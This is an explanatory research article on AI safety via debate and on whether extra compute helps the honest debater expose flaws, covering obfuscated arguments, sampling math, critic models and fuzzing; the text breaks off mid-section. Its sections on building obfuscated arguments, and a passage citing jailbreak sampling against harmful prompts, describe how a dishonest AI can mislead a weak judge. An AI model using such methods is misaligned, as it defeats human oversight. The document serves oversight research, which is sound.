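# Extra search and inference compute for the honest side in AI debate

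## Why a flaw can exist without the honest debater finding it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check on their own. Two AI systems argue about a claim, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate one, decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, which seeks ways to give accurate training feedback to systems that know more than their supervisors.

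In the basic game, both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater learns over many games to raise its chance of winning. Both can be copies of one model, which is called self-play.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for the judge to read, and the judge hears only the single path that the debate follows. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described one debater as having a tree of claims in mind and the other as moving down it, looking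 for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent searches hard and finds only a sound leaf, that is evidence for the whole tree.

The outcome then depends on whether the opponent's search finds the flaw. Irving and colleagues hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they treated whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. A refutation here means an error, a counterexample or a failing test that shows a claim is wrong.

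Many versions of the game have a proposer, who gives an answer and supports it, and a critic, who challenges it. The honest side is whichever debater holds the correct position on the disputed claim, so it can be either one. The proposer may be right while the critic raises a false alarm, or the proposer may be wrong while the critic struggles to show why. In the 2018 game, both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign one debater a wrong answer anyway, to see whether it can win.

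### The assumption of unlimited computation

Irving and colleagues backed their hope with a theorem. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. They then showed that optimal play before such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, the proposer deserves to win when

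∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when the proposer has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, it has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts. The assumption about computation sits in the words "for every reply". If even one winning reply exists, the critic counts as having it, whether or not any real system could find it.

In one of their examples, the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The proposer gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, so the critic names that half, the proposer splits it again, and the process repeats. For numbers of n binary digits, about n halvings lead to a single number, which the judge can easily test for primality. But to know which half is wrong at each step, the critic has to count the primes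 itself, and the best known method for that takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps.

The paper's one experiment gave the debaters something close to this ideal. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed six pixels in all to a judge that could not see the rest. Each program searched through 10,000 simulated continuations per move. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. This result is good for honesty, but the game was small enough for search to cover well.

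Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* bases its argument for debate on the premise that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah listed the further assumption that the debaters are powerful enough to find the supporting arguments. A defeater can exist even if the debaters are not powerful enough to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption of unbounded debaters too strong.

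### What happened with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, tested debate with people as both debaters and the judge. Debaters who understood physics well argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who did not. A typical question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

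Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, steered attention away from weak points and shifted the meaning of earlier statements. So the team changed the rules. Each debater now had to support a position with a few short claims, the opponent objected to particular ones, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection only, until the judge faced a narrow point. A debater could also cross-examine a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who did not know where the argument had gone since. (With humans, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for the copy.)

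These rules made evasion much harder, but they also exposed a problem that pinning debaters down would not solve. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that a flaw exists, but neither knows where it is. The honest side can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

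As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had suspected from theory that computationally hard cases would exist, but were surprised by how easily people could produce them in ordinary language. The evidence is qualitative. They published example arguments rather than win rates, and had not systematically given the arguments to other experts to see who could find the error, so it is unknown how much more time or skill the honest side would have needed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, still names the problem these arguments pose as the primary failure mode for the step where debate has to reproduce the verdict of a full examination.

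### How to build an obfuscated argument

The dishonest debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantive enough to help the case if it is false and the judge accepts it. It also has to sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure on these new claims. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected useful falsehoods that together imply almost anything.

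Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where the hiding is exact. Let F be a false claim, and let A be some proposition that neither debater can decide, with even odds of being true. The dishonest debater asserts two things:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F (if A, then F)

Together, the two claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, so the critic would have to decide A to say which. The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way. To defend the first claim, A, it takes a new undecided proposition B and asserts "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A". If A is true, both hold. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. The debater uses a third proposition, C, to split the second claim in the same way. There are now four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be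 the false one.

Each further round doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. Twenty rounds give 1,048,576 claims. If close study could settle any single claim, a critic choosing at random would have to study about half a million for an even chance of finding the flaw. But a critic who could decide whether A is true could discard half the tree, and twenty such decisions would locate the flaw. Whether the flaw stays hidden depends on what the debaters can work out, so extra computation looks like a natural remedy.

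### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest side can answer yes with a simple calculation. If N is prime, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, for any whole number a that N does not divide. A single such a that leaves a different remainder proves that N is composite. A computer can do this calculation almost instantly, but the result does not reveal the factors. The honest side's argument is the test result and a proof that the test is valid.

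The dishonest side picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X, so there is none at all. It chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. The honest side knows that at least one of the two claims is false but cannot tell which.

A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debaters can limit the debate to that range, where RSA-2048 has exactly one. As in the prime-counting game, the dishonest side can keep halving the range, and after roughly a thousand halvings a single candidate remains, which the judge can check with one division. Reliably picking the half where the dishonest claim is false would amount to factoring the number, and a critic who guesses instead will almost certainly end at a candidate that is not a factor, where the dishonest claim is true.

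Factoring is hard only with the methods that people and machines now have, and those methods are improving. In September 2026, Weis (2026, *RSA-896*) factored an 896-bit number from the same series with the AI model Claude. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which. Those findings did not break RSA-2048, according to a *Financial Times* story that cites two people familiar with the matter and was relayed in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). A fast factoring method would make this obfuscated argument easy to refute, even if the argument itself stayed the same.

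### Why the judge cannot tell

In the RSA debate, the dishonest side can copy the honest side's complaint and say of the proof about the primality test, "I don't know which step is wrong, but one of them must be." The judge then has two long arguments, and each side claims that the other's contains an error but can't say where. Checking a few steps barely helps, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

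A fixed rule doesn't solve the judge's problem either. If a critic must point to a specific flaw to win, a dishonest debater wins by making an obfuscated argument. If general suspicion is enough, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

Barnes and Christiano do not think that RSA-2048 would defeat a debate. The honest side could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is meaningful evidence in the first case and weak evidence in the second. The honest side had no similar explanation for the physics arguments. Honest and dishonest arguments alike were long and had many steps that all had to hold, so these features did not help identify the dishonest ones. Two honest examples had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and the sharpest disagreement at the ends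 of the branches was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater there, a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure. An experienced physicist may feel that an argument approaches a problem in a suspiciously messy way, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to pass on to a layperson step by step.

### Finding, confirming and convincing

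To refute an argument, the honest side has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real to avoid raising a false alarm, and convince the judge. These steps can take vastly different amounts of work. With RSA-2048, nearly all the work is in finding a factor, since one division both confirms it and convinces the judge. In the physics debates, convincing the judge also took a lot of work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a case from software in which the steps are easy to tell apart. A proposer submits a large change to a program. To find an error, a critic looks for an input on which some function returns the wrong value. Running the function on that input would confirm the error. The proposer may still defend the code by citing a library's documentation, and the critic must then reduce the dispute to something the judge can look up, such as which version of the library is in use.

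Extra inference compute, meaning computation spent when a model runs, can take several forms:

- More samples: the critic drafts many objections, and a scorer picks the best one (best-of-N).
- Longer reasoning: the critic works for longer on a single attempt before it objects.
- Search with tools: the critic runs code, tests or solvers, or looks things up, to hunt for a counterexample.
- More debate: the two sides argue for more rounds, or replay the debate down other branches.

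Any of these might help with any of the three steps, but nobody knows in advance which debater is honest and should therefore get them.

Barnes and Christiano argued that if the honest debater has bounded resources, one can essentially trust only the conclusions it could verify with those same resources. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the method's reach from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a yes answer has a proof short enough for a randomized polynomial-time algorithm to check. Debate then loses much of its purpose, because the debaters could write out the entire proof and a checking model could read it. Arguments that survive a few errors are easier to trust, since a false one must contain many flaws and random checks will tend to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built protocols around that property, as did Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) later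 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. When a single bad step can overturn a long argument, more compute lets the honest side check a longer argument, but the dishonest side can respond by adding steps. In the logical construction above, one more round of splitting doubles the number of claims that a critic without a better method has to search.

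## More samples and longer reasoning in the search for a flaw

Suppose that a proposer's argument is false and that one attempt by the critic finds the flaw with probability p. If the critic makes N independent attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a small probability p of finding the flaw, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/p attempts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That is about 3,000 attempts at p = 0.001 and 3 million at p = 0.000001. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the first search uses 30 million tokens and the second 30 billion.

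For a single flaw, extra attempts help a lot once N is large enough. At p = 0.001, going from 3,000 to 6,000 attempts cuts the chance of a miss from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400. But the critic doesn't know p in advance, and p depends on what counts as finding the flaw. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), which proposes a protocol in which models criticize answers to hard questions, counts a critique as valid only if it includes a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier upholds within a fixed budget. Against an obfuscated argument, a critic can easily say that some step must be wrong, so p may be close to 1 for a general suspicion but close to 0 for a witness, and the formula is useful only with the value for a witness.

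### Why averages mislead

The formula holds for a single flaw, but not for an average across flaws. If the critic finds one flaw in half of its attempts and never finds a second flaw, ten attempts at each will almost always find the first and never the second, so the critic succeeds about 50% of the time. Applying the formula to the average p of 25% would instead predict 94%.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 math contest problems. Based on its measured rate for each problem, ten attempts per problem would solve 61% of the set. The figure would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of them.

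A Beta(a, b) distribution is a common way to describe how p, the chance that one attempt finds a given flaw, varies across flaws. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), so when a is below 1, many flaws have p close to zero. After N attempts, the critic has probably found the flaws with p well above 1/N, and most of those it has missed have p below 1/N. The share of flaws with p that low is proportional to N^(−a), so the share still missed falls at roughly the same rate. With a = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share missed. Cutting it tenfold takes about 2,150 times as many attempts (10^(1/0.3)).

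Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from small research models in the Pythia family, which made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the basic formula predicts. Averaged across all problems, it fell as a power law, with exponents from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. (The fitted quantity is the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the average failure rate once that rate is small.) They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of p, the success rate per attempt, behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The exponent therefore depends on how many problems have a very low success rate.

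Their second data set is closer to a search for flaws, because the attempts were jailbreaks, altered versions of 159 harmful prompts meant to get a model to comply. For text prompts, the exponents ran from about 0.26 to 0.49, so cutting misses by another factor of ten takes between 110 and 8,000 times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, with misses falling faster than any power law, because every prompt broke it within the sampling limit and there was no group of nearly impossible cases.

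The exponent may be different for a debate critic, since these data come from solving problems and breaking safeguards. Nobody deliberately set the difficulty in these data, but a dishonest proposer can look for arguments whose flaws have a p near zero. The average over ordinary errors then won't reliably predict how many attempts the critic needs.

### Shared blind spots

Repeated samples from one model differ by chance but draw on the same knowledge and habits. If the model lacks the fact that would expose a flaw, p is zero for that flaw and no N is large enough. *Heimdall* (2025) describes a model trained to verify solutions to contest mathematics, which can check each solution up to 64 times and keep the answer that the checks favor. It judged solutions by two other models correctly about 90% of the time. The method failed on three problems, all involving spatial reasoning, at which Heimdall's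 base model is weak.

Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the cases the first one misses. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B on the 128 contest problems and found a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates on individual problems. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, splitting the samples between them would have raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

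It isn't clear how much a critic from another developer would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were more likely to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two responses was better, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from one provider. The tasks are different enough that both findings could be right.

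Findings about capability are more consistent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same for more accurate models. This is a particular problem for self-play, because a critic that is a copy of the proposer will tend to miss the errors that the proposer failed to detect, however many times it samples.

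### How longer reasoning differs from repetition

A longer attempt can build on its own intermediate results. Suppose that exposing a flaw takes five connected deductions and a short attempt ends after three. Then p is zero for the short attempt, and a thousand short attempts will fail too, because repetition increases N without changing p. Longer reasoning can raise p, since an attempt with room for all five deductions has some chance of success.

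If a long attempt uses as much compute as m short ones, it is the better choice when its chance of success is above 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that a single short attempt succeeds. This threshold is close to mp when mp is small. With p = 0.001, an attempt ten times as long needs about a 1% chance of success to beat ten short ones.

An early mistake in a long chain of reasoning can spoil everything after it, whereas a new sample starts from the beginning. Longer reasoning also doesn't always remove a blind spot. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares two kinds of automated grader, language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at high effort.

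### False alarms

In some attempts, the critic misses the real flaw and objects to a correct step instead. If this happens in 1% of attempts, a critic who makes 3,000 attempts, each with a 0.001 chance of finding the flaw, will find it about 3 times and raise about 30 false alarms.

| Chance of finding the flaw per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Expected real hits | Expected false alarms at 1% |
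|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 3 | 30,000 |

More sampling doesn't improve the ratio of hits to false alarms, because both grow together. If the proposer's argument is correct, 3,000 attempts still produce 30 objections, all of them wrong. The usefulness of the search is therefore limited by how well the filter after it separates real flaws from false alarms.

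Suppose a filter lets through 90% of the real hits and 1% of the false alarms. At p = 0.001, it leaves 2.7 real hits and 0.3 false alarms on average. At p = 0.000001, it leaves 2.7 real hits and 300 false alarms. To keep the same ratio of real hits to false alarms, the rate at which the filter passes false alarms has to fall in proportion to p.

Iyengar derives a formula that covers this case. Let r be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes the filter, and s the probability that it passes at all. If the system then picks at random among whatever passed, its chance of ending with a correct result after N attempts is

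(r/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the first factor sets the ceiling, however many attempts are made. In the example with p = 0.001, that ceiling is about 90% with the filter and 9% without it. Iyengar's data are about solutions to problems, but the same algebra applies to objections.

Taking a majority vote over several runs of the filter may or may not help, depending on whether its mistakes are random. On a set of 500 contest problems, Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over nine calls to these judges accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, slightly more than the 50.7% for a single call. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, errors were less widely shared, and using nine calls instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the system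 had 64 candidates to choose from.

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code containing a security bug he had already found by hand. Without tools, o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding the bug takes 36 runs and yields about ten false reports. When he gave the model about 12,000 lines that included the same bug, it succeeded in only 1 of 100 runs, and he put the ratio of signal to noise at roughly 1 to 50. One success is a weak basis for an estimate, but if the true success rate was 1%, a 95% chance of finding the bug would take about 300 runs. Checking the other reports from the longer input was still worthwhile, because they included a real vulnerability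 that Heelan hadn't known about.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what they cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for OpenAI's automated code reviewer. The value of reporting a finding is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves ten hours, that checking a report takes half an hour, and that a false alarm causes another half hour of disruption. A report is then worth making if it has more than about a 9.5% chance of being right. The unfiltered search at p = 0.001 falls just short, with 3 real hits in 33 objections, or about 9.1%. Losing a debate may be far worse than losing half an hour, in which case the critic needs a much higher chance of being right before it objects.

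Some systems use separate components for the search and the filter. The method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides a mathematical solution into pieces, has an "error proposer" look for mistakes in each piece and sends every alleged mistake to an "error validator". The filter can be almost perfect when it runs a program or checks a formal proof, but in most other cases it is another model with its own blind spots.

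### The first experiments with written critiques

Before models could reason at length, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human examples to summarize some aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People with these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When a summary had been written to mislead, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

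Saunders and colleagues then asked whether a model can state every flaw it detects. They drew two answers from a model and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If models could put every flaw they detect into words, the second method should have worked at least as well as the first.

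On the summaries, critiques were a worse guide, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Critiques also did worse on a logic task that only required the model to name a violated condition. They did better on addition and on RACE, a reading-comprehension task, so the gap depends on the task. Some of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of particular errors. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor, and so predict a flaw without knowing what it is. Either way, the critic is in the same position as the honest debaters in the physics experiments, who knew that an argument was wrong but could not show where.

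The study also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the model wrote several critiques, kept the one it scored as most helpful and used it to revise its answer. Critiques selected this way led to better revisions, though the results were noisy. Writing several revisions without any critique and keeping the best one seemed an even better use of the samples.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and described each bug. The team asked them to make sure that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three samples, which made the bugs harder to find. The team then used people's ratings of critiques of this code to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

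CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

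McAleese and colleagues added a search at inference time. The system forced the critic to quote a passage from the answer and comment on it, drew four continuations, kept the two that a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) scored highest, and repeated the process from those two. Four rounds produced 28 candidate critiques. The system then chose the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage quoted.

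A larger bonus makes the final critique list more problems, so it misses fewer bugs but invents more. The search produced longer, more complete critiques for a given rate of invented problems, but it didn't remove the trade-off. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

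The team also took ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless" and ran a version of the critic on it that didn't use the search. Where the critic claimed a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Still, the critic found errors that the first raters had missed, though about three quarters of its claims did not hold up as serious problems.

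### Measurements with reasoning models

Later studies vary the amount of checking more directly. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check a proof several times and rejected the proof if any check reported an error. On 300 graded solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, this rule kept improving as the number of checks grew, while majority voting hardly changed.

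Rejecting a proof when any check reports an error can catch flaws that a majority vote would usually miss. If each check independently has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one of nine checks will find it 87% of the time, but a majority will find it only 2% of the time. The any-error rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each check has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, nine checks reject 37% of correct proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and describes the same tradeoff. Further runs can add reported errors but never remove one, so the share of flawed proofs caught tends to rise while the share of rejections that are justified tends to fall.

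Huang and colleagues got the best results by having the model check smaller and smaller pieces of a proof. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error, so it makes at most seven checks. On the full set of 1,000 graded solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%. The share of correct proofs that it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

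Reading each part of a proof up to three times catches more flaws, but the improvement is much smaller than the basic formula would suggest. If every flaw had the same 66% chance of being found in each reading, three readings would catch 96% of them. Evidently some flaws are much harder to find than average, or the readings share blind spots, or both.

The fall in accepted proofs is partly due to mistakes in the data set's labels. The team reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof labeled correct. In 10 of them the model had found a critical error that the human graders had missed, in 6 the error was minor, and in 4 the objection was nonsense. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Treating every reported error as real therefore works well with GPT-5-mini but badly with Qwen3-30B.

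The evidence conflicts on whether models should repeat a check or reason for longer. Huang and colleagues found that, for GPT-5-mini, repeated checks improved results more per token than a higher reasoning setting. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark on which models check difficult proofs step by step, found the opposite. Three OpenAI models gained substantially from longer reasoning, but drawing many quick samples from the smallest of them, gpt-oss-20B, had little effect and didn't match one careful pass. *Hard2Verify* suggests that quick samples do badly because each step has to be worked through in order. The way samples are combined probably matters too, since Huang and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that majority voting fails for verification. Repetition seems to work when a single attempt has a fair chance of finding the flaw and one valid hit settles the matter.

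Trębacz and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1-Codex could find code issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, and varied how many tokens it could use. It found a large share of the serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. More tokens mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. This suggests that extra compute can help more with rejecting false flaws than with finding real ones. However, the test included only known issues, so any new bugs found through longer reasoning would not have counted. Performance also fell faster with smaller budgets on model-written code than on human-written code. If that holds in debate, a critic of AI-written arguments needs more compute than tests on human errors would suggest.

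Huang and colleagues also measured how many tokens checking uses when it is part of solving a problem. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Answering directly, it scored 13 of 42 points and used the equivalent of 129,000 output tokens. When it revised its proofs until they passed 12 parallel checks of the whole proof, it scored 17 points and used about ten times as many tokens as answering directly. With checks on smaller and smaller pieces, it scored 22 points and used about eight times as many as answering directly. It scored zero on two of the problems each time. These are single runs on six problems, so the exact scores mean little, but checking smaller pieces scored higher with fewer tokens than checking whole proofs, and neither method helped where the model had no useful starting point.

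### What a fixed multiple of compute can close

If the honest side needs ten times as much compute as the dishonest side, whatever the size of the problem, a tenfold budget is enough. Heelan's experiment may be a case of this kind. When the amount of code grew almost fourfold, the success rate fell from 8% to about 1%, and roughly eight times as many runs would make up for the drop. Extra compute helps more gradually if the share of flaws still missed follows a power law. At a = 0.3, each tenfold increase in the budget halves that share, but it never reaches zero.

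The obfuscated argument built from undecidable propositions is much worse, because each round of splitting doubles the number of claims that may hold the one flaw. If each attempt can settle one claim chosen at random, then after n rounds p is 1/2^n, and a 95% chance of success takes about 3 × 2^n attempts, or about 3 million after 20 rounds and more than 3 trillion after 40. A critic who keeps a list and never checks the same claim twice needs about a third as many attempts, but two more rounds of splitting more than cancel that saving.

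A compute budget a thousand times as large lets the critic keep up for about ten more rounds, since 2^10 is 1,024. The dishonest side can then add another ten. Each further round takes it about the same small amount of compute, because the debate follows a single path through the claims and it doesn't have to write them all out. The honest side's budget would have to double with each round. The filter would also have to become more accurate, because p halves with each round while the false alarms per attempt stay the same. Even if the filter never passed a false alarm, the critic would still have to make the attempts.

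Longer reasoning could break this pattern if it let the critic determine whether the propositions behind the splits are true. But the construction assumes that neither debater can do this, and a fixed multiple of reasoning tokens does not guarantee that either could.

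## Searching for counterexamples and bugs with tools

A critic that can run programs does not have to spot a flaw by reading. It can try many cases mechanically, and running a failing case again confirms that the failure is real. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used an AI agent in this way and found a bug in a code library for Amazon's cloud service. One of the library's functions is supposed to split a dictionary, which is a table of names and values, into smaller chunks. Suppose that a proposer claims that this function works. A critic could refute the claim in five steps:

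1. Turn the claim into a property that a program can check. "It works" is too vague, but "the chunks add up to the original dictionary" is specific enough.
2. Generate candidates, in this case dictionaries and chunk sizes of many kinds.
3. Run the function on each candidate and check the property. (With a solver or a proof assistant, the critic attempts a proof at this point.)
4. Reduce the failing case. If the first failure has 40 entries, the critic removes entries for as long as the failure persists. Two entries and a chunk size of one are enough here, because the function returns the first chunk over and over.
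5. Give the judge the small case, the result that the property requires and the command that reproduces the failure.

The judge can run the command without understanding the code or knowing how the critic found the case. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), where models look for bugs in short Python programs, the check is fully automatic. A counterexample is a single call to the function. It counts if a correct reference program handles the call without error and the program under test returns a different value, crashes or runs out of time. Debaters will often have no reference program that both accept, and the check then depends entirely on the property from the first step.

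The speed of each check limits how many candidate counterexamples a critic can try. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses small Python programs that check a mathematical counterexample in tens of milliseconds, while checks in the proof language Lean take seconds. On one processor, a million checks take less than six hours at 20 milliseconds each and 23 days at two seconds each.

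### What each tool can find, and what a clean result proves

The simplest form of fuzzing feeds a program random inputs and watches for crashes. If N independent inputs all pass, the failure rate on inputs generated the same way is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. This bound covers only inputs the generator tends to produce and failures the test can detect, so a dishonest proposer can defend a program that fails on one input the generator will almost never produce.

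Suppose a program fails only when a four-byte field holds one particular value. A random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it, so a 95% chance of finding the bug takes about 13 billion inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing can need far fewer. It records which parts of the program each input reaches, then keeps and modifies the inputs that reach new parts. If the program compares the field one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer can find the bytes one after another. At about 256 tries per byte, this takes about a thousand tries aimed at the right field. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme, Cadar and colleagues, 2020) describes how this feedback takes a fuzzer gradually deeper into the code, while built-in checks called sanitizers help it recognize errors.

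A critic looking for the flaw in an obfuscated argument gets no such feedback. For example, a critic who tries a wrong factor of RSA-2048 learns almost nothing about where the right one is.

If a coverage-guided fuzzer finds no failures, this shows only that the code it reached did not fail on the inputs it tried. The 3/N bound does not apply because each input depends on earlier ones. Reaching a line of code once also doesn't test it with every possible value.

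Property-based testing checks a general rule, such as "decoding an encoded message returns the original", on many generated inputs, so it can catch wrong answers that don't crash the program. A clean result has the same limits as in random testing: 100 independent passes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The value of a clean result also depends on the property chosen. If the only test of a sorting function is that its output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass.

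A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, or proves that none exist. Some fuzzers use one to find an input for each path through a program. In the four-byte example, the solver can get the required value directly from the comparison. A proof that no failing input exists is much stronger evidence than any number of clean tests, but it covers only what the critic encoded, such as inputs up to a certain length. If the solver runs out of time, the result proves nothing. This would happen with factoring RSA-2048, even though a critic can easily encode the problem.

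Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof. Epoch AI points out that on ProofBench, a set of graduate-level mathematics problems, the Lean compiler, rather than a judge, decides whether a model's proof counts. A critic can refute a claim by proving its negation. If the critic finds no such proof, the claim may be true, or it may be false but hard to disprove.

A debate could instead require the proposer to supply a proof in Lean. This would stop an obfuscated argument, because the checker would reject the false step. It would also exclude every true claim that the proposer can't formalize and prove.

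### Why new bugs cost exponentially more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, studied how many more bugs a fuzzer finds with more machines. Their data come from more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran LibFuzzer four times on each of 263 programs and 20 times on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, for six hours each time. They also ran a second fuzzer, AFL, for days on six more programs, and for three months on one of them.

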